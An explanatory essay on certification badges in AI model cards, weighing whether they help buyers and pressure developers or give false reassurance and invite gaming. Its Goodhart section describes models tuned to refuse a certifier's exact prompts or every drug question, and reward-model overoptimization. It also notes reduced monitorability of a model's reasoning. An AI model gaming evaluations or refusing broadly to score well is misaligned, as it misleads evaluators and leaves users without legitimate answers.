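# Certification badges on AI model cards and whether they change what developers and users do

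## What model cards and their badges say

A model card is a short, structured document for potential users of an AI model. It describes what the model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it tends to fail. Most cards sit on model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face where developers publish and download models. The large laboratories publish much longer versions called system cards. Some cards now also carry a badge, a small mark that stands for a test result, a degree of openness or an outside body's approval. Few people will read a whole system card before they choose a model, but they can read a badge in a second.

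### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented the format at a conference in January 2019. Organisations were already using models in hiring, medicine and policing, with little or no documentation of how well the models worked or for whom. Commercial face recognition, for instance, made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after the systems were in use.

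The template has nine sections. *Model details* gives the developer, version, date and licence. *Intended use* describes the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the part on uses to avoid on warning labels for food and toys. *Factors* covers anything that may affect performance, such as a person's age or skin type, or the camera. *Metrics*, *evaluation data* and *training data* explain how the developer measured the model and what data it was tested and trained on. *Quantitative analyses* gives the results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. The last two sections are *ethical considerations* and *caveats and recommendations*.

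The proposal gives developers a good deal of discretion. It does not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it allows for cases where they cannot provide details of the training data. Many real cards leave whole sections blank. The proposal also does not include an overall grade. Its central idea was to report results separately for different groups of people, so that readers could see where a model that works well on average fails for one group. A badge instead combines many results into one mark.

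Model cards have many kinds of reader. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* lists developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and the people a model affects, and acknowledges that it is difficult to write a single document for all of them. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, report a worry that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. They mention certification labels as one response, in which an expert audits the system and the label summarizes the findings in a form a lay person can use.

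On Hugging Face, the card is the main text of a model's page. The developer writes it from scratch or with the hub's template or form. Beside it, the hub shows evaluation scores, which it reads from separate files stored with the model. The hub generates its own marks from data in those files, but a badge image inside the card comes from whoever controls the page. To check a pasted badge, a reader has to trace it to the awarding body's own record.

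### Labels, badges and certificates

A label is a short, standardised statement about a product. It can be a mark, a grade, or a few facts in a fixed layout, like the nutrition panel on a cereal box. A badge is a label that consists of a small mark, which is either present or absent. A graded label has several levels, so it can show a poor result as well as a good one. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) presents prototype labels for two image-recognition models. They are modelled on the European Union's energy labels and show predictive quality beside the resources each model consumes. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for the paper compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. In 2025, Hugging Face, Salesforce and partners launched a similar working label, the AI Energy Score, which gives a model one to five stars for how little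 energy it uses on a task compared with other models.

Labels also differ in how they are obtained. In certification, a certifier checks a product or an organisation against a written standard and awards a label. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) uses "audit" for the testing and "certification" for the assurance that a third party gives afterwards. In a self-declaration, the developer labels its own product without an outside check. Readers can't tell which kind of label they are seeing from how official it looks. Brajovic and colleagues, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, thought it highly likely that most companies could assess their own AI applications and then apply the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Notices that an AI produced a given picture or text are a separate matter because they describe the content, not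 the model.

### Three questions to ask of a label

To interpret a badge, readers need to know whether the developer, the platform that hosts the model, or an outside body vouches for the claim. They also need to know whether the badge covers the documentation, the company's procedures, a test result, or a capability. Finally, they need to know whether anyone would have seen a bad result. People tend to skip this last question, but without an answer they can't tell whether a model lacks a badge because it failed or because nobody applied for one.

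| Label | Who vouches | For what | Would a bad result show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face "verified" mark | The platform | That a score came from a run on its own computing service | Only if the developer leaves the score up |
| ARC Prize Verified badge | An outside nonprofit | A score on unpublished puzzles | Yes, on the nonprofit's leaderboard |
| AILuminate grade | An outside consortium | How often a chat system gives harmful responses | Yes after an official test; practice results stay private |
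| AI Energy Score | A project of Hugging Face and partners | Energy used on a set task | Yes, as a low number of stars |
| Model Openness Framework class | The developer, through a questionnaire | Which parts of the model are public, under which licences | Partly: there is a lowest class, but a closed model has none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier | The organisation's procedures for managing AI | No, the certificate has no failing grade |
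| Know Center seal | An outside research centre | Seven broad criteria | No, the seal has no failing grade |
| A laboratory's capability level | The developer | How far a model has dangerous abilities | Yes, if the laboratory publishes the level |

### Marks for test results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions used to score models. Hugging Face launched Community Evals, its present system for displaying these scores, in February 2026, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). The owner of a benchmark registers it with Hugging Face's hub. Each model's scores are stored alongside it in small text files, and the hub copies the scores to the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard.

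*Evaluation Results*, Hugging Face's documentation for a feature it still calls a work in progress, lists four badges. "Verified" means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, using a testing program called Inspect, and produced a cryptographic token that the hub accepts as valid. "Community" means that someone has proposed the score but it has not yet been merged into the model's files. "Leaderboard" links to the benchmark, and "source" links to logs or some other origin of the number. A valid entry needs only the benchmark, the task and a figure, so a score without the verified badge may be supported only by the claim of the person who entered it.

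Anyone can submit a score, even an embarrassing one, for any model. But the model's author can close the proposal or hide the result, according to a guide from EvalEval, a research coalition that collects evaluation data. EvalEval also runs its own site with a "verified" checkmark, but *Get a verified checkmark* defines the word differently, to mean that the numbers arrived through the submitting organisation's own Hugging Face account. Because this checkmark identifies the sender and doesn't require anyone to repeat the test, a developer that ran its test badly or invented the figures could in principle still earn it.

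The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks on which a system has to work out unfamiliar tasks. Developers were announcing ARC-AGI scores at product launches and in fundraising, but they chose data and wrote prompts differently, so nobody could compare the scores. The foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* gives this as a reason for the badge. Under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation chooses which models to test and runs the test itself on unpublished tasks. To qualify, a commercial provider must take in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many paying customers has to build models that do more than pass one benchmark. The score comes from a single run, which may cost at most $10,000. The foundation publishes the results within 30 days of finishing the evaluation, or of the model's release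 if it was not yet public.

Developers may show the badge only next to a verified score, but there is no minimum score. A model that solves 3% of the puzzles can be verified just as one that solves 90% can, and both appear on the foundation's leaderboard. Presumably, only the stronger model's developer would use the badge in its publicity.

A grade from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, is about safety. For an official test of a chat system, its AILuminate benchmark uses 12,000 unpublished prompts across twelve categories of hazard, and a group of evaluator models identifies the responses that violate a written standard. MLCommons converts the share of violating responses, *v*, into a grade by comparing it with the share for a reference system, *r*:

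- Poor: *v* is more than 3*r*
- Fair: *v* is more than 1.5*r*
- Good: *v* lies between 0.5*r* and 1.5*r*
- Very Good: *v* is less than 0.5*r*
- Excellent: *v* is below 0.1%, whatever *r* is

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference as a composite of the two models that score best among freely downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference gave violating responses to 2% of prompts, for example, "Good" would cover rates from 1% to 3%, or 120 to 360 violating responses out of 12,000, so two models with the same grade could differ threefold. Only "Excellent" is a fixed standard, at fewer than 12 violating responses out of 12,000. If MLCommons rebuilt the reference from safer small models, an unchanged chat system could drop from "Good" to "Fair".

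Each test consists of one prompt and one response, which excludes hazards that develop over a conversation. MLCommons publishes the results in English and French, with a separate grade for each hazard. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let a developer quote the overall grade if it also gives the language, the benchmark's version, the exact system and the date it looked up the grade. They forbid any suggestion that MLCommons endorses the product. They also forbid publishing results from the practice tests, so a developer can take those tests without making a poor result public. In February MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a simpler "Risk Label", which would condense benchmark results for purchasers and other non-specialists.

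### Openness classes

The Model Openness Framework, from the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data Foundation, ranks models by which components the developer has released. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation by an IBM engineer, lists the requirements for Class III, the lowest class: the model's architecture and final parameters, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, a model card, and a data card describing the datasets. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data. Class I also requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them, parameters saved partway through training, and a research paper. Every component needs an open licence.

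According to LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Framework (MOF)*, the developer answers 16 questions in an online tool, which calculates the model's class. No certifier assesses the model, and LF AI & Data calls the result a self-service score. Some developers then paste the class badge into their model card with a link to the tool's record. The result is easy to check for a self-declaration, because outsiders can see whether the files are there and read the licences.

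The framework has few requirements for the model card itself. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), the paper that introduced the scheme, says a card "should" cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations, and "must" have an open licence. In technical standards, "must" marks a condition and "should" a recommendation, so on a literal reading a card with little detail would qualify if it had the right licence. None of the framework's classes concerns safety, and a developer can release every file behind a model that gives terrible advice.

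### Certificates for procedures

The International Organization for Standardization introduced ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 as a standard for the policies, processes and safeguards an organisation uses to manage AI. To earn the certificate, an organisation has a certifier audit its AI management system. Gauthier and Leist, both of IBM, announced the company's certification in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification*. They specify that the certificate is for the management system of IBM's Granite language models, but a hurried reader could easily think Granite itself had passed a test.

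MLCommons points out that the standard does not specify what to measure to show that a given model stays within acceptable risk. MLCommons has an interest in saying so, because it offers benchmarks to fill the gap, but an example leads to the same conclusion. A certified company could have two chat models, one of which gives dangerous medical advice ten times as often as the other. It could test both, record the difference, put somebody in charge of the problem and review progress every quarter. Its procedures may then be in perfect order, and one certificate can cover both models. A customer learns from the certificate that the company has a routine for finding and handling faults, but not which model to pick or whether either is good enough.

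Know Center, an Austrian research company, can award its Trustworthy AI seal to a single model as well as to a tool or service. It judges applicants on seven criteria, including data protection, human oversight, economic viability and "Digital Humanism". Its experts assess the product against a guideline, the applicant commits to regular self-assessments, and Know Center issues a seal with its own identification number. The seal lasts 24 months, and Know Center may revoke it. Know Center requires an assessment during a research or prototype phase, and a developer can revise a model many times in the two years that follow. The seal also doesn't show how a product performed on each of the seven criteria.

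### Capability levels

Frontier AI laboratories grade their own models for dangerous abilities. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Astra did this to a browser and an operating system kernel in expert-led testing.

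Unlike a seal of quality, a high level on this scale is a warning. It obliges OpenAI to adopt stronger safeguards, and the company published it about its own product. But OpenAI also wrote the scale, made the judgement, and can change the scale. Two weeks before the Astra rating, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines the levels. The level also covers only cybersecurity. InfoQ noted that the same model's system card recorded a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, which the "Critical" label doesn't indicate.

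Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" can be mistaken for grades of how safe a model is. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the company's original policy, the levels were names for sets of required safeguards, and the capabilities that made those safeguards necessary were defined separately. A higher level therefore meant stricter protection around a more dangerous model. Anthropic, too, decides for itself whether a model crosses a threshold. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it has also included Risk Reports, in which the company commits to quantifying the risk across all the models it has deployed.

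### One card, five marks

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a chat model called Heron. A clinic wants a model to answer patients' questions in German, in conversations that may last twenty minutes. Heron's card carries five marks.

Hugging Face's "verified" badge appears next to Heron's score of 41% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The clinic can be fairly confident that the test ran on Hugging Face's service and that the result was 41%. It cannot tell how Heron did on tests that Larkfield chose not to post, and its patients won't be asking the kind of questions GPQA contains, such as those on quantum mechanics.

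The next item is an AILuminate grade of "Good" for English. When given one English prompt at a time, Heron gave harmful responses about as often as the reference system, within the wide range that "Good" allows. The clinic would benefit from looking up the separate hazard grades on MLCommons' site, but it would still know little about how Heron behaves in German or fifteen minutes into a conversation.

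With a Class III openness badge, Larkfield declares that the clinic may run Heron, adapt it and build a product on it. The clinic can confirm this by opening the files. It has no right to expect the training data, so it may be unable to find out what medical material Heron was trained on.

The ISO/IEC 42001 logo applies to Larkfield as a company. A certifier found that Larkfield's way of managing AI met the standard, possibly before Heron existed.

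Last, Larkfield rates Heron "below Critical" for cybersecurity, which means the company judges, on its own scale, that Heron cannot break into well-defended computers unaided. That judgment may be right, but it has no bearing on patients.

The clinic can't answer its question from any of the five marks. A line under "intended use" in the card saying that Larkfield did not build Heron for medical advice would have helped the clinic more than all five marks together.

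The clinic's staff might not read that far, and might stop once they see the five marks. People who favour labels expect buyers to make better choices with them, and companies like Larkfield to improve their models to earn them. Critics expect buyers to mistake the marks for general approval, and companies to work on getting the marks rather than on improving their models. The two sides disagree about whether labels change what developers and users do, and about whether any change is the one the labels' designers intended.

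## The case for badges: better choices and pressure on developers

The argument for badges comes from the economics of hidden quality, which studies markets where sellers know how good a product is and buyers don't. A developer has tested its model for months and read the complaints, while a clinic choosing between four models has a demonstration, a price and perhaps a model card. If the clinic can't tell which model is good, it won't pay more for the good one, and a developer that spent money on quality can't earn it back.

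A credible badge could help in two ways. Users may read it and choose better models, or developers may improve their models because a buyer, rival, journalist or procurement officer might check the badge. Supporters of badges often treat these as one effect, but the second could work even if hardly any users read the badge. The second also needs a more accurate badge than the first does.

### The market for lemons

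In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the used-car market to illustrate the problem. After months of driving, owners know whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon". Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars to want to sell. Once they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

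In Akerlof's numerical version, cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer, so a sale at the right price would benefit both sides. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them. Those cars are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners, and therefore three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Nobody will pay *p* for that, whatever *p* is, so no cars are sold.

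Akerlof counted lost sales as part of the cost of dishonesty, as well as what cheated buyers lose. He also noted that a seller who raises quality in such a market gets little of the reward, because the improvement mostly raises the average quality for everyone. He listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and the licences and diplomas that certify skilled workers.

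### How accurate a badge has to be

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose a good model is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 7 to supply, a bad one is worth 2 and costs 1, and half of all models are bad. Without labels, a buyer expects a model to be worth 6 on average and will pay no more than that. Suppliers of good models would lose at least 1 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers then find only bad models and pay 2. The total gain from each pair of one good and one bad model is 1 instead of the possible 4.

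Now add a free badge that every good model earns, along with a share *q* of the bad ones. A badged model is worth, on average,

(10 + 2*q*) / (1 + *q*)

and good suppliers stay as long as this is at least 7, which means that *q* can be at most 0.6. If the certifier charges a fee of 1, good suppliers need a price of 8, and the limit on *q* falls to one third.

| Share of bad models that earn the badge | Share of badged models that are bad | What buyers will pay for a badged model | Good supplier's profit, free badge | Good supplier's profit, fee of 1 |
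|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 8.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| one third | 25% | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 7.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

This supports the case for badges, because even a poor badge can keep good suppliers in the market. At the limit of 0.6, three of every eight badged models are bad, yet good suppliers remain and buyers get what they pay for on average, though a clinic that gets one of the bad models does not. The fee column helps explain why a cheap, sloppy badge can compete with a strict one. A certifier that charges 1 has to keep out more than two thirds of the bad models to do any good, while a free self-declaration can let in half of them and still keep good suppliers in the market.

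So far the example takes *q* as given, but bad suppliers also have reason to want the badge. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that a signal can separate good from bad only if it costs the good ones less. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 for an employer and another produces 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, perhaps because the second group finds studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't get the education, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity.

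In the market for models, a reliable badge raises the price a bad supplier can get from 2 to 10, so that supplier would pay up to 8 for it. A good supplier can afford at most 3. Any flat fee high enough to deter bad suppliers would also deter good ones, so the test itself has to separate good suppliers from bad ones. If each attempt costs 1, good models pass the first time and bad ones pass one time in ten, a bad supplier would spend 10 on average to get a badge worth at most 8, and has no reason to try.

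Spence's model also suggests that badges may not improve products. In his example, education shows which workers are already productive but doesn't make anyone more productive. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups perfectly, so raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 makes the productive workers get more education and gives employers no new information. A badge could likewise sort models accurately without improving any of them, and a tougher certificate could be more expensive but no more informative.

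### Why developers might improve

The second route works only if a developer with a bad model finds it worthwhile to pay the extra 6 it costs to supply a good one. Without labels, the developer won't pay it, because buyers can't tell a good model from a bad one. With a perfect badge, the developer earns 3 on a good model and 1 on a bad one, so it has a financial reason to improve.

With an imperfect badge, a developer can also leave its model alone and hope it passes. Suppose the badge is free and one bad model in seven gets through. A badged model then sells for 9. A developer that improves its model earns 2. One that doesn't has a one-in-seven chance of earning 8 and a six-in-seven chance of earning 1, which also averages 2. If more than one bad model in seven gets through, leaving the model alone earns more than improving it. That limit rises towards one in four as other developers improve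 their models and buyers come to value the badge more. So a badge that lets through half of the bad models would keep good suppliers in the market but give nobody a reason to improve.

The second route, pressure on developers, can work even if few customers check badges. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose chat model Heron carried five marks, has 10,000 customers, of whom 200 ever check a badge. One of the 200 is a health ministry that spends as much as 2,000 ordinary customers combined and buys only badged models. Larkfield may well fix Heron to keep the ministry as a customer, and since it sells the same model to everyone, the other customers get the fix too. They benefit less if the ministry's concerns differ from theirs, such as where Larkfield stores data, and not at all if Larkfield builds the ministry a separate version.

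*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for applying this reasoning to AI. It argues that certification gives developers credit for meeting a standard and exposes them if they don't, and that it suits AI especially well because many of the qualities people care about are hard to observe. Some, which economists call credence attributes, show up only over many uses. For example, one applicant turned down by a hiring model can't tell whether the model is biased, but a certifier that collects thousands of decisions can. Others, which the paper calls Potemkin attributes, are invisible from outside however long one watches, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the model before release. Someone with inside access has to check these. Customer reviews work reasonably well for restaurants, but they would miss many credence attributes and all Potemkin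 attributes.

Cihon and colleagues make a conditional case for certification, which they say can fail in two ways. A certifier may give the label to products that don't meet the criteria, or a product may meet the criteria without serving the purpose behind them. To avoid the first failure, they want repeated assessments by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence. The process should be light enough not to deter good applicants, and applicants that fail should lose customers or reputation. Several of the marks on today's model cards don't meet that last condition, since nobody outside learns which companies failed an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

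They also rated four types of AI certification, using seven existing or proposed programmes. They judged self-certification easy to run but poor at ensuring that the label matches the facts. Third-party certification of AI systems did better, though how much better is unclear, because its rating on this point is "high" in the summary table and "medium" in the text. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, informed by studies of management standards in other industries. A badge puts pressure on developers only if somebody wants it, and a certifier can't create that demand alone. Malta's voluntary scheme, one of the seven programmes, was carefully designed. It launched in 2020 with a dedicated regulator, accredited auditors and an expectation that government procurers, businesses and consumers would ask for certified systems. When the paper appeared in 2021, no developer had applied.

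Rivals are another source of pressure. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by dozens of researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, criticizes AI companies for publishing ethical principles that no outsider could check. It calls for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. "We will act in society's interests" is too vague to test, but a promise to follow a specified procedure for handling data can be compared with what the company did. Where the evidence is secret, the report suggests giving an outside auditor confidential access, so that the auditor can say publicly whether the claim is accurate without revealing the company's secrets.

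Supporters of badges expect users and governments to raise their standards once they can check developers' claims, and also hope to avoid a "race to the bottom". A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. If it suspects the rival of skipping them, it is tempted to do the same, even if both companies would rather be careful. If each could confirm that the other was testing properly, neither would have to cut corners out of fear. A badge that rivals believed could provide that confirmation even if no users read it, provided that it covered the work the companies were tempted to skip.

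Brundage and colleagues recommend audits and research into how to fund them, but don't propose a badge for model cards. A badge would be a short public summary of an audit's result. They also don't think checking is enough on its own, and want governments and standards organisations to align developers' incentives with the public interest. They explain why verification ought to change behaviour, but give no measured example of an AI developer behaving better because of it.

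### Why silence might not protect a bad model

An obvious weakness of voluntary badges is that developers with poor results can leave them off. But Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that silence shouldn't help a seller with a poor product. He imagined a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but can't lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to state the true number, even when it is low. This holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitor to expose him.

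With several sellers, the process starts with the best and moves down, which is why economists call it unravelling. Suppose five developers privately run the same safety test and their models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 50. The developer with 90 gains by publishing.
2. The silent four now average 40, and buyers know it. The developer with 70 publishes.
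3. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes.
4. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
5. Only the model with 10 is left, and buyers can work out what its silence means.

If this happened with model cards, nobody would need to make disclosure compulsory. The process requires claims that buyers can verify, disclosure that costs almost nothing, and buyers who treat a missing score as a sign of a bad one. If buyers instead keep assuming that any model without a published score would get 50, the process stops after two developers have disclosed. Buyers then overrate the models that score 30 and 10.

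AI models partly meet the first condition. Grossman's example of a verifiable claim is a diamond's weight, and a downloadable model's benchmark score is similar, since anyone with the right hardware can rerun the test. His example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its model is "safe" is also uncheckable until somebody specifies a test. For such claims, Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them about quality, so the seller does best to offer a full one. Warranties suit AI less well because his argument assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas the chance that a chat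 model gives harmful advice also depends on what people ask it.

A developer can add an existing score to a Hugging Face page in minutes, but an outside audit takes money and staff time, and small developers can spare less of both. Even a moderate cost can halt unravelling early. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 35 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, since 90 less 35 is 55, which is more than the 50 that buyers assume for a model with no published score. The developer with 70 would be left with 35, which is less than the 40 that buyers now assume, so it does not publish, and neither do the developers below it.

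Harbaugh and Rasmusen show in *Coarse Grades* that a pass/fail badge can tell the public more than exact scores, because more sellers take part. In the example, if the certifier keeps the scores private and awards a badge to any model that reaches 50, the top three models earn it and buyers assume each one is a 70, the average of the three. After the cost of certification, each developer is left with 35. If one dropped out, buyers would assume its model was a 20, the average of those without the badge, so all three have reason to stay. Buyers can no longer tell the 90 from the 50, but they can now tell those models from the 30 and the 10, which they couldn't do with exact scores. The argument depends on certification being costly, because exact scores are better when disclosure is free.

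The condition that silence counts as bad news looks the weakest for AI, because buyers must be suspicious and also know that there is something to hide. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) assumes that the buyer can detect when a salesman is withholding information. It mentions, but does not pursue, the case where the buyer doesn't know how many facts the salesman has. That is the usual situation on a model hub, where a developer may have run forty tests and posted the best eight, run only eight, or run none. Someone who uploads a model as a hobby probably has no safety result to conceal.

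Milgrom solved a related case in which the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst result reported. A row of badges on a model card calls for the same caution. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) expect voluntary disclosure through model cards to fall short of what the theory promises, because AI suppliers can highlight flattering benchmarks and say little about limitations. Sellers in other markets also disclose less than unravelling predicts, and the reason why is the first theoretical question that Dranove and Jin (2010) take up in their review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. A hub could partly compensate by printing "no result submitted" beside every model without a score, but experiments would be needed to show whether users would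 then assume a poor result.

### What the argument predicts

If the first route works, people who see badges should choose better models than people who don't. The difference should be largest for qualities that a short trial doesn't reveal, such as bias or rare dangerous answers, because users can already judge speed and writing style. Badges that raised trust but left users equally keen on good and bad badged models would not improve their choices. Badged models should also be better than unbadged ones by some measure other than the badge's own test.

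If the second route works, the models themselves should change. Developers whose models narrowly fail would repair them and apply again, and the repaired models would do better in ordinary use and on tests that the certifier didn't run. Longer model cards attached to unchanged models would be evidence against this route, as would scores that rise only on the benchmark behind the badge. The effect should be strongest where a large buyer insists on the badge, and it may appear even where most users surveyed ignore the badge.

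If unravelling is happening, the developers with the best results should disclose first, middling ones should follow as they begin to lose users by staying silent, and after a few years only the worst should still be silent. If middling developers stay silent for years without losing users, buyers are not treating a missing badge as bad news, and a voluntary scheme will mostly identify models whose developers were happy to publish anyway.

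## The case against badges: false reassurance and gaming

Sceptics argue that badges can do harm in two ways. Badges can falsely reassure users, who stop looking for problems and end up with worse models than they would have chosen otherwise. Badges can also encourage gaming, because once a badge is worth money, developers work on the test result instead of the quality it is meant to reflect. Either argument could hold without the other. For example, users could misread a badge even if every developer had earned it honestly.

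### When users stop checking

The reassurance argument has four premises:

1. The claim behind a badge is narrow. An AILuminate grade, for example, covers replies to single prompts in one language.
2. Many users take it for a broad claim that the model is safe or good.
3. Users who believe the broad claim skip checks they would otherwise have made, such as reading the card's section on intended use or trying the model on their own questions.
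4. Those checks would have caught more unsuitable models than the badge does.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Users who misread a badge but never checked anything anyway are mistaken, but no worse off.

Even a mathematical guarantee can be misread in the way the second premise describes. Researchers working on "certified robustness" prove that a model's answer will stay the same if an input changes only within a set limit, such as when an image is slightly altered. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI security, argues that presenting this as a guarantee can create a false sense of security, because real attackers don't have to stay within the limits the proof assumes. This claim about users is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

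*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, comes closer to a measurement. It combined focus groups with a survey, and participants appeared to use the label to judge whether a claim was true, when it should have prompted them to examine the claim. Whether an image is AI-generated doesn't determine whether the claim it illustrates is true. Because the study examined labels on images, not models, it supports the second premise only by analogy.

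Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish a central route, in which people weigh the content of a message, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on a quick cue. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes certificates as cues that people can process by the peripheral route without effort. Sceptics worry about this because they want users to make the effort. Fischer and colleagues also allow that a label could prompt people to think harder about the trade-offs between a system's properties. If so, a panel with several figures is probably less risky than a single mark.

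Auditing may reassure people in a similar way. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) draws on two older accounts of audits in other fields. According to Pentland, an audit puts something people can't inherently trust into a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with. According to Power, auditing includes making things auditable, which involves negotiating what counts as acceptable knowledge. Neither process requires a better product, so a developer can reorganise its records to suit a certifier, and the public can feel comfortable, without any change to the model. In a more political criticism, *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) warns that the pursuit of accountability can run into decoys, and directs attention to the people who fund and develop AI.

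Whether badges leave users worse off depends on how many users were already checking models themselves. Suppose a clinic's own week-long trial catches 90 of every 100 unsuitable models, while a certifier refuses the badge to only 50 of them. Clinics that rely on the trial alone would accept 10 unsuitable models, those that rely on the badge alone would accept 50, and those that use both would accept 5, if the trial works equally well on badged models.

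If every clinic ran trials before the badge, the badge does harm once more than one clinic in nine drops its trial. But clinics that never ran trials used to let all 100 unsuitable models through, and the badge halves that number. If fewer than five clinics in nine ran trials before the badge, it reduces the number of unsuitable models in use even if all of those clinics stop. The reassurance argument is therefore more convincing for banks and large hospitals, which employ people to test software, than for someone casually choosing a free model.

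### Goodhart's law

The gaming argument holds even if users make no mistakes. It applies when a badge is worth money but is based on a measure only imperfectly related to the quality people want. It also requires that raising the measure directly costs less than raising the quality, and that neither buyers nor the certifier can tell which a developer has done. A developer that wants the badge will then raise the measure directly, and buyers will pay for an improvement that hasn't happened.

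The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. It describes a regulator that cares about a goal *G* but knows only a metric *M*, so it chooses a threshold *c* and permits whatever has *M* ≥ *c*. A badge with a pass mark works the same way, with the certifier as the regulator.

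*Regressional* Goodhart requires no misbehaviour. If a score is the true quality plus random error, high scorers tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose true safety is normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 90 then has an expected safety of 86, so a model card showing the score overstates the model's expected safety by 4 points. Higher scores still indicate safer models on average, but any inexact test tends to overstate the safety of high scorers.

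In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that held for ordinary scores no longer holds at very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low in winds beyond their design limit. Similarly, among ordinary chat models, those that refuse more harmful requests may well be safer. But a developer could raise its score by the last few tenths of a per cent by making its model refuse every question that mentions a drug. The model would then have a top safety grade on its card but would not answer a patient who asked about an accidental overdose.

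*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone improves a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose careful teams have tended to write complete model cards and build safer models. A hub's staff notice the correlation and introduce a badge for cards with every section filled in. Developers then fill in the sections truthfully without changing their models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility in training. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic scorer may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

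*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For instance, a developer that obtains the certifier's prompts can train its model to refuse exactly those prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. Supposedly, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, if a certifier gave a badge for repairing many flaws, a developer could profit by leaving flaws in its first release.

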